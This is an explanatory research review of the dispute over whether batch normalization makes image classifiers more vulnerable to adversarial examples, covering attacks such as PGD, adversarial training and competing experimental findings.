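# Batch normalization and adversarial vulnerability: the dispute, the evidence and the alternatives

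## How batch normalization and adversarial training work

Batch normalization (BN) is a layer in a neural network that rescales the network's internal values using averages over a batch of inputs. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced it to speed up training, and within a few years it was standard in image classifiers. These classifiers can mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call this weakness adversarial vulnerability, and since 2019 they have disagreed about whether BN makes it worse. Much of the disagreement depends on what the layer computes during training and what it computes afterwards.

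### The batch normalization layer

The usual image classifier, a convolutional network, passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The network trains on batches of, say, 32 images. It labels the images in a batch, a loss function measures how wrong the labels are, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss.

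BN works on one channel at a time. It gathers every value of that channel, over all positions and all images in the batch, and computes

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu)^2, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}}+\beta .$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $m$ values of the channel and $y_i$ is the value that replaces it. For a batch of $N$ images and a channel of height $H$ and width $W$, $m = N \times H \times W$. The values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The small constant $\kappa$ prevents division by zero (most papers write it as ε, which this report uses for something else below). The network learns the multiplier $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$.

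The statistics in the formula, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, are computed from each batch. The scale and shift parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, are learned weights that change only when gradient descent updates them. Ioffe and Szegedy added these parameters so that normalizing would not limit what the network can represent. If $\gamma$ equals the standard deviation and $\beta$ equals the mean, the layer outputs its original input. A network can use separate statistics for two kinds of input while sharing the parameters, or share the statistics and use separate parameters. Part of the dispute is over whether the statistics or the parameters cause the harm.

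During training the layer uses batch statistics, the mean and variance of the current batch, so its output for one image depends partly on which other images happen to be in the batch. That is awkward in a finished product, where the same photograph should always get the same label. The training software therefore keeps a running average of the batch means and variances, and at test time the layer uses these running statistics instead. Every quantity in the formula except $x$ is then a constant, and the layer reduces to

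$$y = a\,x + b, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\kappa}}, \qquad b = \beta - a\,\mu_{\text{run}} .$$

If a channel has a running mean of 3, a running standard deviation of 2, $\gamma = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, the deployed layer doubles each value and subtracts 5 for every image (ignoring $\kappa$). Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, remark that strictly speaking such a layer performs no normalization at test time. Because the running statistics are fixed, an attacker cannot shift the deployed network's $\mu$ or $\sigma$ by altering an image. If BN makes the deployed network easier to fool, it must do so through the fixed multipliers $a$ and through the weights that training with BN produced.

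By 2018, most deep learning models used BN by default because it made training much faster and less delicate. Ioffe and Szegedy's baseline classifier needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Adding BN cut this to 13.3 million steps, and also raising the learning rate fivefold and making some other changes cut it to 2.1 million. Without BN, the same higher learning rate made the weights grow without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy credited a steadier distribution of values inside the network. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues cast doubt on that explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They injected random, constantly changing noise after each BN layer, which made the distributions less steady than in a network without BN, yet training went almost as well as before. They argue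 that BN instead makes the loss a smoother function of the weights, so larger steps are safe. Adversarial vulnerability concerns how the loss changes with the input image, which is a different property.

### Layer, instance and group normalization

Three related layers use the same formula as BN but compute each mean and variance from a single image. They differ from BN and from one another only in which values share a mean and variance. Suppose a batch holds two images and the layer has four channels, each a 2 × 2 grid, for 32 values in all.

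| Layer | Values that share one mean and variance | How many values | How many means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | one channel, both images | 8 | 4 |
| Layer normalization | all four channels of one image | 16 | 2 |
| Instance normalization | one channel of one image | 4 | 8 |
| Group normalization (two groups) | two channels of one image | 8 | 4 |

BN and group normalization each average eight values in this example, but BN takes them from both images and group normalization takes them from one. All four layers then apply a learned scale and shift to each channel. The per-image layers need no running statistics because they compute the mean and variance from each image in both training and testing. An attacker who changes an image therefore also changes the statistics used to normalize it, whereas a deployed BN layer uses fixed statistics.

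In ordinary image classification, BN was slightly more accurate than its closest alternative. Wu and He trained the same 50-layer network on ImageNet with each type of normalization, at 32 images per processor. The error rate was 23.6% with BN, 24.1% with group normalization, 25.3% with layer normalization and 28.4% with instance normalization. BN did worse with small batches, which give poor estimates of the mean and variance. At two images per processor, its error rate rose to 34.7%, while that of group normalization stayed at 24.1%.

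### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an image that it correctly assigns to class $y$. An adversarial example is a second image $x'$, close to $x$, that $f$ assigns to some other class. "Close" needs a number, the perturbation budget ε. In the most common version no pixel value may change by more than ε:

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon .$$

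Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a typical budget lets each value change by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. This is often written 8/255. Some papers limit the overall Euclidean length of the change instead. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on images altered by a particular attack within a particular budget, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless both the attack and the budget are reported.

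Attacks with small budgets greatly reduce an undefended network's accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that a crude attack with a budget of 2, which computes the gradient only once, lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 78.4% to 30.8%. Random noise of the same size or larger does far less harm because its direction isn't chosen to cause errors.

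The direction comes from the same calculus that trains the network. Training asks how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights to reduce it. An attacker who has the weights asks how the loss changes with each pixel and moves the pixels to increase it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed doing this in a single step, adding or subtracting ε at every pixel according to the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

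1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has gone beyond the budget, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x}\,\ell\big(f(x^{(t)}),y\big)\right).$$

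For example, suppose a pixel's original value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the pixel moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better. PGD can still fail badly, though, missing adversarial examples that exist and making the network look more robust than it is.

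The usual reason is gradient masking, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes as a defense that lacks useful gradients for building adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them. High confidence alone can cause this. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability $p_y$ that the network gives the correct class, and its gradient shrinks toward zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 leaves every decision the same, but the probabilities go to nearly 0 or 1 and the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has nothing to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published defense with this problem. PGD succeeded against it once they divided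 its output scores by a constant.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these replaces cross-entropy with a loss that does not change when the output scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries changes to the image and checks the network's output, up to 5,000 times per image. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

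Two of the central papers in the BN dispute relied mainly on PGD. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, used 20 steps and said they did not intend a formal security evaluation. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, used 2,000 steps and a budget of 16, with each attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class. Causing a specific error is harder than causing any error, so the two papers' robust accuracies are not directly comparable. If PGD is the only evidence of a robustness gap between a network with BN and one without, some of that gap could come from one network's gradients being easier to follow.

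### Adversarial training

The most widely used defense is to train on adversarial examples. At each training step the software attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. Write $x^*$ for the attacked version of $x$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, put the main variants into one loss, averaged over the training data:

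$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x^*),y\big).$$

The weight λ sets how much the adversarial images count.

When λ = 0, the second term vanishes, leaving standard training on clean images only. When λ = 1, the first term vanishes, leaving pure adversarial training. This is the method of Mądry and colleagues, who framed it as a contest in which the attacker picks the allowed change that maximizes the loss and training picks the weights that minimize that maximum. When λ = 0.5, clean and adversarial images count equally, which is mixed adversarial training. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) calls the pure form "Madry-AT" and the mixed form "Hybrid-AT", but other papers use different names.

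Adversarial training improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, all tested with AutoAttack at a budget of 8. They averaged 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best model without adversarial training had 99.5% clean accuracy.

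The choice of λ also determines which images supply the BN statistics. In standard training they come from clean images, so at test time BN normalizes attacked images with the mean and variance of clean ones. Pure adversarial training reverses this, so BN normalizes clean test images with statistics from attacked ones. In mixed training, the statistics depend on how the batches are put together. Kurakin and colleagues, who were among the first to combine BN with adversarial training on ImageNet, advised putting both kinds of image in every batch. They replaced 16 of each 32 images with attacked versions and gave each of those 0.3 times the weight of a clean image in the loss. BN then computed a single mean and variance over the whole batch.

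*On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (Walter, Stutz and Schiele, 2022) notes that adversarial training remains the usual way to get robust networks and that batch normalization (BN) remains common in it, even though other researchers argue that BN increases vulnerability. In November 2026, *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues) proved that a BN network's worst-case sensitivity to its inputs can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

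### The competing views

Galloway and colleagues, and later Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021) in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, argue that BN itself makes a network easier to fool. Xie and Yuille blame the use of one set of statistics for both clean and adversarial images, so they give each kind its own BN layers. Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, find that BN helps because adversarial training is unstable without it. Wang and colleagues accept Xie and Yuille's diagnosis but would remove the BN layers and use networks designed to train without any normalization.

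## The view that batch normalization itself weakens networks

The most direct test of whether BN harms robustness is to train the same network twice on clean images, once with BN layers and once without, and then attack both. Galloway and colleagues did this in 2019, and Benz and colleagues later repeated it on more networks. BN nearly always raised clean accuracy, but it lowered accuracy against multi-step attacks in every pair that either group reported. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, a 2024 paper on a different problem, also reports that removing the BN layers made networks more robust but lowered test accuracy and made training harder.

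Galloway and colleagues argue that the loss occurs because normalizing discards information about the size and spread of a network's internal values, which blurs the distances between inputs. Benz and colleagues instead argue that BN leads a network to rely more on patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Galloway and colleagues' comparisons

Galloway and colleagues used VGG for most of their tests. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers designed without BN in mind, and the number after "VGG" is the number of layers. Newer designs developed alongside BN, so removing it from them may have more than one effect. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, and downloaded VGG networks already trained on ImageNet. They attacked the networks using 20-step PGD with a limit on how much each pixel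 could change.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy, no BN | Clean accuracy, BN | Robust accuracy, no BN | Robust accuracy, BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% (one BN layer) | 95.9% | 20.3% (one BN layer) | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG11 | 88.6% | 89.8% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, VGG13 | 89.3% | 90.4% | 29.2% | 20.6% |
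| ImageNet, VGG16 | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 90.9% | 91.8% | 34.2% | 24.5% |

In the ImageNet rows, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. BN lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 11 points on that measure, and by 2.4 to 4.2 points when only the top answer counted.

Galloway and colleagues rescaled each dataset to zero mean and unit variance and set the perturbation budgets in those units, so the budgets need converting before these figures are compared with others. They used 0.03 for SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, and assumed that pixel values ran from −1 to 1 for SVHN and from −2 to 2 for the other two. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the budgets are about 4 for SVHN, 2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.6 for ImageNet, all well below the common budget of 8.

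The comparison using WideResNet, a 28-layer residual network, is less clean than the VGG comparisons because its two versions differ in their starting weights as well as in their number of BN layers. To train WideResNet with little normalization, Galloway and colleagues used Fixup, which chooses starting weights that let a deep residual network train stably. Their Fixup version still has one BN layer, just before the final classification.

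They also ran PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change. On SVHN, this reduced accuracy to 22.0% without BN and 1.6% with it. On CIFAR-10, VGG8's accuracy fell to 65.6% without BN and 59.7% with it, but those two figures are too high. The Euclidean budget included every change that the per-pixel budget allowed, so a full-strength attack would have left at most 52.9% and 35.7%.

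Because a low learning rate might have put the BN networks at a disadvantage, Galloway and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 networks with BN a starting rate ten times higher and trained both kinds for up to 350 epochs (passes through the training data). The gap in robust accuracy for VGG8 hardly changed, with 55.6% without BN and 40.6% with it. BN also made it possible to train 16- and 19-layer versions, but their robust accuracy was only about 29% and 30%.

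The results for random noise were less consistent. Galloway and colleagues tested networks on a benchmark of 19 kinds of image damage, including noise, blur, snow and compression. BN lowered accuracy on every type of noise at every intensity, and VGG13's accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 64.5% to 43.6%. Across all 19 kinds, though, BN raised the error rate by only about two points. On ImageNet, BN sometimes improved accuracy under noise, raising VGG16's from 60.7% to 65.4%.

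That mismatch between noise and attacks on ImageNet led Galloway and colleagues to ask whether gradient masking had distorted the PGD results. They built adversarial images on one network and tested them on another, which requires no gradients from the target. VGG11 with BN was 42.4% accurate on images built on the version without BN, compared with 58.8% when they tested the plain network on images built on the BN version. They concluded that masking was not the explanation.

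However, the asymmetry could also arise because attacks built on plain networks may be stronger, and the rest of the data supports this. Images built on plain VGG11 left VGG13 with 37.8% accuracy without BN and 42.9% with it, so they did more harm to the plain target. Images built on VGG11 with BN did more harm to the BN target, leaving 45.0% accuracy with BN and 58.2% without it. In these tests, an attack worked better on networks of the kind it was built on, and the results do not settle whether BN networks are weaker in general.

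### Benz and colleagues' comparisons

Benz and colleagues compared nine pairs of networks: four on ImageNet, two on SVHN and three on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network using PGD with 20 steps and two budgets, a Euclidean length of 0.25 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1) and a per-pixel change of 1/255. They repeated each attack with a loss computed from the network's raw scores, which avoids the flat gradients that high confidence can cause. BN lowered robust accuracy in all 36 comparisons. The independent evidence comes mostly from seven of the pairs, because the two ImageNet VGG pairs came from the same public library that Galloway and colleagues used.

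If normalization itself weakens networks, other normalization layers should weaken them too. Benz and colleagues tested this on seven of the networks. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under the Euclidean attack, in percent.

| Data and network | None | Batch | Layer | Group | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG11 | 95.4 / 63.9 | 96.3 / 51.2 | 96.3 / 56.8 | 96.3 / 56.4 | 95.9 / 45.8 |
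| SVHN, VGG16 | 95.8 / 62.2 | 96.4 / 52.9 | 96.2 / 59.6 | 96.2 / 59.5 | 96.6 / 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 90.1 / 51.3 | 92.5 / 39.3 | 90.5 / 42.4 | 90.7 / 39.4 | 88.4 / 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91.9 / 34.0 | 93.7 / 28.6 | 92.5 / 28.9 | 92.8 / 26.7 | 90.7 / 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 92.2 / 29.2 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 92.6 / 6.4 | 93.4 / 10.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 66.5 / 30.4 | 70.5 / 16.8 | 68.4 / 19.7 | 69.0 / 19.8 | 63.1 / 14.3 |
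| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 71.6 / 28.0 | 76.5 / 19.5 | 71.1 / 17.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 | 68.0 / 13.7 |

Every type of normalization lowered robust accuracy on every network. Only BN mixes information across a batch, so this mixing cannot explain why the other three lowered it too. Instance normalization was the least robust in six of the seven rows. Benz and colleagues suspect this is because it removes information about style, such as overall color, which an attacker limited to small perturbations cannot change much.

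One of their experiments gave the opposite result. Under the single-step gradient attack, with a budget of 4/255, the networks with BN were more robust (51.3% against 23.3% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and 38.1% against 28.2% for ResNet50). A single step works well only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction across the whole budget, and in BN networks the direction changes more quickly. PGD is less affected because it takes many steps. If PGD also missed some adversarial examples for this reason, it would miss more of them on BN networks, making those networks look more robust than they are. This kind of masking therefore cannot have produced the gap that both groups found.

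### Robust and non-robust features

Benz and colleagues' explanation rests on a theory from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In this theory a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Take a problem with two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

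$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0 .$$

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition for every positive γ. Suppose two features each have an average $y\,f(x)$ of 0.5, and an attacker can lower the first by at most 0.1 and the second by 0.8. The first keeps an average of at least 0.4 and is robust, while the second falls to −0.3 and points to the wrong class. Standard training treats the two features equally because its loss depends only on clean images.

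To show that real datasets contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabeled the image with that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images scored 63.3% on the ordinary test set, where guessing would score 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of ordinary images.

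They also built a training set meant to hold mostly robust features. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. They then gave the new image the original's label. A network given only standard training on this set was accurate and fairly robust, even though it had never trained on an attacked image.

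Benz and colleagues conjecture that BN shifts a network toward non-robust features. They tested this with both recipes, training a ResNet18 with and without BN. On the set with only non-robust features, the network without BN never did better than guessing. The network with BN also stayed at 10% at first but began to learn after about 25 epochs.

Benz and colleagues then built a dataset in which each image's robust features pointed to one class and its non-robust features to another. With BN, the network's accuracy in predicting the robust features' class peaked at around 80% within a few epochs, then fell sharply, while its accuracy in predicting the non-robust features' class slowly rose and overtook it. Without BN, the network's predictions followed the robust features throughout training. They infer that networks learn robust features first and that BN is crucial for learning the non-robust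 ones later.

This is the best evidence for their account, but it has two weaknesses. Networks without BN are harder to train, and both versions used the same training settings. The network without BN may have failed to learn the difficult dataset because it needed a different learning rate or more time, even if it could use non-robust features. The non-robust features also came from a ResNet50. If that network contained BN, as the standard design does, the test used features that a BN network had already found useful.

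Results on damaged images give this account weaker support. Adversarial training is known to help networks cope with noise but make them worse on fog and low contrast. Benz and colleagues infer that noise mainly damages non-robust features, while fog and low contrast mainly damage robust ones. Their VGG16 networks with BN did worse on noise and better on fog and contrast, as the account predicts. Galloway and colleagues' results agree on noise but not on contrast, where BN improved WideResNet by 4.9 points but worsened VGG8 by 4.4.

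### Adversarial examples that do not use features

Newer work casts doubt on whether robust accuracy at such small budgets reveals much about features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and asked how many adversarial examples use non-robust features. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation changes a predictive pattern in the image, it should also change the copies' predictions. If their predictions hardly change, the attack has exploited a flaw specific to the original network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

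For a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks that the copies hardly reacted to fell from about 64% at a budget of 1/255 to 0.2% at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues estimated that changing the predictive patterns takes, on average, a per-pixel change of about 3/255 or a Euclidean length of 0.38. Benz and colleagues used smaller budgets of 1/255 and 0.25. Many of the attacks behind their robust accuracy figures may therefore have exploited bugs, so a lower figure for BN does not by itself show that BN networks use more non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues did not compare networks with and without BN, so nobody knows how the bugs divide between them.

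The supposedly robust training set is not purely robust either. A network trained on Crawford and colleagues' version kept 42.2% accuracy at an attack budget of 3/255. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 used non-robust features, which the network had evidently learned from the "robust" images. Benz and colleagues built their set of conflicting features starting from images of this kind, so its two sets of cues were probably less separate than they intended.

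Walter and colleagues found a further sign that the two categories overlap. They adversarially trained only the BN layers of a network with fragile features, and it became moderately robust. A network with random features did not when trained the same way. Evidently, some combinations of fragile features are more robust than the features themselves.

### Attacks that transfer to other networks

An adversarial image built on one network often fools another, a property researchers call transferability. An attacker who cannot see inside a target can therefore build the attack on a substitute. Benz and colleagues predicted that substitutes without BN would work better, because they expected robust features to be common to more networks.

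The prediction held. On ImageNet, attacks built on a ResNet50 substitute with BN fooled five other architectures 69% of the time on average. Removing BN from the substitute raised the rate to 89%. The rate rose most against Inception-V3, an older and quite different design, from 34% to 72%. With VGG19 as the substitute, the average rose from 42% to 58%. Removing BN also made attacks transfer better on CIFAR-10 and with three more elaborate attack methods. Stopping the substitute's training early improved transfer too, which fits the finding that networks learn robust features first.

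Ilyas and colleagues had instead argued that attacks transfer because separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features. They found that a ResNet50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned best from its non-robust features. From this explanation alone, we might expect a substitute that relies more on non-robust features to produce attacks that transfer better, but Benz and colleagues found the reverse.

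The two findings can both be true if an attack on a more robust network has to change patterns that more networks use. Benz and colleagues' data fit this reading, since the best substitute was an adversarially trained ResNet50, with an average success rate of 97%. The transfer results are therefore good evidence that networks with and without BN learn different features, but less direct evidence about how easily an attacker can fool either one.

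### Is it only the price of higher accuracy?

BN networks are usually more accurate on clean images, and more accurate networks are often less robust whether or not they use BN. Among Galloway and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks without BN, going from 8 to 13 layers raised clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.7% and lowered robust accuracy from 55.6% to 40.3%. BN might simply trade robustness for accuracy, as adding layers did. In Benz and colleagues' terms, a network with BN learns more useful features of every kind, including some that are fragile.

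Benz and colleagues saw this problem and looked for a measure of robustness that does not depend on accuracy. They called it local input gradient similarity, or LIGS. It compares the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at an image $x$ with the same gradient after adding a little random noise ν:

$$\text{LIGS} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x \ell(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right].$$

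This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over images and noise. A value of 1 means they point the same way, and a value near 0 means the noise has turned the gradient to an unrelated direction. The formula does not measure whether the network's answers are right, so a network can score high or low at any accuracy.

LIGS fell during standard training and was lower with BN throughout. Layer, group and instance normalization also lowered it, while changing the network's width, depth or training algorithm made little difference. Fixup gave almost the same clean accuracy as BN but a higher LIGS, so clean accuracy does not account for BN's effect on LIGS. LIGS also appears to matter for robustness. When Benz and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded high LIGS, robust accuracy rose a great deal and clean accuracy changed little.

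LIGS does not measure robustness itself. For example, a two-class classifier that takes a fixed weighted sum of the pixels has a gradient that points the same way for every image of a class, so its LIGS is exactly 1. Yet changing each pixel by ε can shift its score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which may be far more than enough to change its answer. LIGS ignores the length of the gradient and the distance to the decision boundary, and both affect how large a perturbation an attacker needs.

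A low LIGS also does not show that a network uses non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that the loss curves sharply around adversarial bugs, but curves about as much around adversarial examples that use features as around ordinary images. A low LIGS means that the gradient changes direction quickly near an input, which is a sign of sharp curvature, so BN's lower LIGS might reflect more bugs rather than more non-robust features.

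Comparing networks of equal clean accuracy answers the objection more directly, and Galloway and colleagues' data contain a few such pairs. The clearest is a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, tested with and without a single BN layer. Its clean accuracy was 97.9% with BN and 98.0% without, but under attack its accuracy fell to 22.9% with BN and 66.7% without.

The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent. An 11-layer VGG without BN and an 8-layer VGG with BN both reached about 90.4% accuracy on clean images, but robust accuracy was 53.7% without BN and 40.6% with it. However, a 13-layer VGG without BN (91.7% clean, 40.3% robust) was slightly less robust than an 11-layer VGG with BN (91.2% clean, 43.8% robust). These pairs differ in depth as well as in BN, so they are only a rough check of BN's effect.

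Benz and colleagues' table of normalization layers also includes six cases, four with instance normalization and two with layer normalization, in which the layer lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Instance normalization took VGG11 on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 88.4% on clean images and from 51.3% to 31.4% under attack. A trade-off between clean and robust accuracy cannot explain a drop in both. BN raised clean accuracy in all nine of their pairs, so the trade-off may account for part of the lost robustness, but the MNIST result makes it unlikely to account for all of it.

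## The view that mixing clean and adversarial inputs is the fault

Galloway et al. and Benz et al. compared networks trained only on clean images. Xie and Yuille studied networks trained to resist attacks, and they make a narrower criticism of BN, that it does harm only when it normalizes clean and adversarial images with the same mean and variance.

### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille's two-domain hypothesis is that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions. Earlier research had found that adversarial images produce noisier patterns inside a network and that a classifier can learn to tell them from clean images. When half of a batch is adversarial, BN computes the mean and variance of the mixture, which may suit neither half.

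Suppose one channel holds four values from clean images and four from adversarial images.

| Values | Mean | Variance | Normalized alone | Normalized with pooled statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2 | 4 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1.07, −1.07, 0, 0 |
| Adversarial: 2, 2, 10, 10 | 6 | 16 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −0.53, −0.53, 1.60, 1.60 |
| All eight | 4 | 14 | | |

The pooled variance is more than the average of 4 and 16 because it also includes the distance between the two means:

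$$\sigma^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}+\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{2} + \left(\frac{\mu_{\text{adv}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{2}\right)^2 = 10 + 4 = 14 .$$

If each group is normalized separately, the two come out identical, and later layers can treat them the same way. With pooled statistics, the clean values are lower than the adversarial values, which are spread twice as widely. In most of these networks, the next operation replaces negative values with zero. If the scale is 1 and the shift is 0, this turns all four clean values into zero, so the difference between 0 and 4 is lost.

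No single learned scale and shift can bring both groups back to −1 and 1, because the clean values need to be multiplied by twice as much as the adversarial ones. A separate scale and shift for each group could do this even with pooled statistics, so the example does not show whether separate statistics or separate parameters matter more. The mismatch also remains after training, because the running statistics are averages of the pooled values.

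### Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments

Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152, a residual network, on ImageNet with a budget of 16. They used a targeted PGD attack with 30 steps for training and 2,000 steps for testing. For mixed training, they put each clean image and its attacked version in the same batch and gave them equal weight. They then kept all the adversarial images and removed more and more of the clean ones.

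Robust accuracy rose from 20.9% with all the clean images to 39.2% with none. It first fell to 15.3% when 60% of the clean images remained, then climbed to 29.1% at 40% and 32.1% at 20%. Clean accuracy fell throughout, from 78.0% to 62.3%.

Next they put all the clean images back but gave the network two sets of BN layers, one for clean batches and one for adversarial batches, each with its own statistics, scale and shift. Both kinds of batch shared all other weights. At test time they tried each set in turn.

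| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.9% | – | – | – |
| Mixed, one set of BN layers | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Pure adversarial | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Mixed, separate BN, adversarial set | 64.4% | 51.8% | 40.9% | 38.3% |
| Mixed, separate BN, clean set | 79.3% | – | – | – |

The strongest evidence for Xie and Yuille's view is that using separate BN layers for clean and adversarial images recovered nearly all of the lost robustness without removing any clean images from training. The clean images therefore cannot be the whole problem, and something about sharing the BN layers must matter.

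Using separate BN sets for clean and adversarial images did not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With the adversarial set, the network behaves much like one trained only on adversarial images, and with the clean set, it behaves much like one with standard training. Clean accuracy with the adversarial set is 13.6 points lower than with mixed training and ordinary BN.

The problem also showed up only when the test attack ran for many steps. Against a 10-step attack, the network with one set of BN layers looked like the most robust of the three. Its accuracy was still falling at the end of the test, from 26.6% at 500 steps to 20.9% at 2,000, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. The other two networks lost half a percentage point or less over the same range.

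Xie and Yuille also tried adversarial logit pairing, an extra loss term that rewards similar output scores for an image and its attacked version. It raised robust accuracy only to 23.0% with one set of BN layers, compared with 35.3% with separate BN layers for clean and adversarial images. Group normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each image, gave 39.0% robust accuracy in mixed training. However, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) later found that per-image normalization did not prevent the loss of robustness.

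### Do the statistics really differ?

To check the hypothesis directly, Xie and Yuille compared the running statistics of the two BN sets in 20 randomly chosen channels from one block of the network. The two sets differed markedly, with larger means and variances in the adversarial set. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between two 26-layer residual networks, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial ones.

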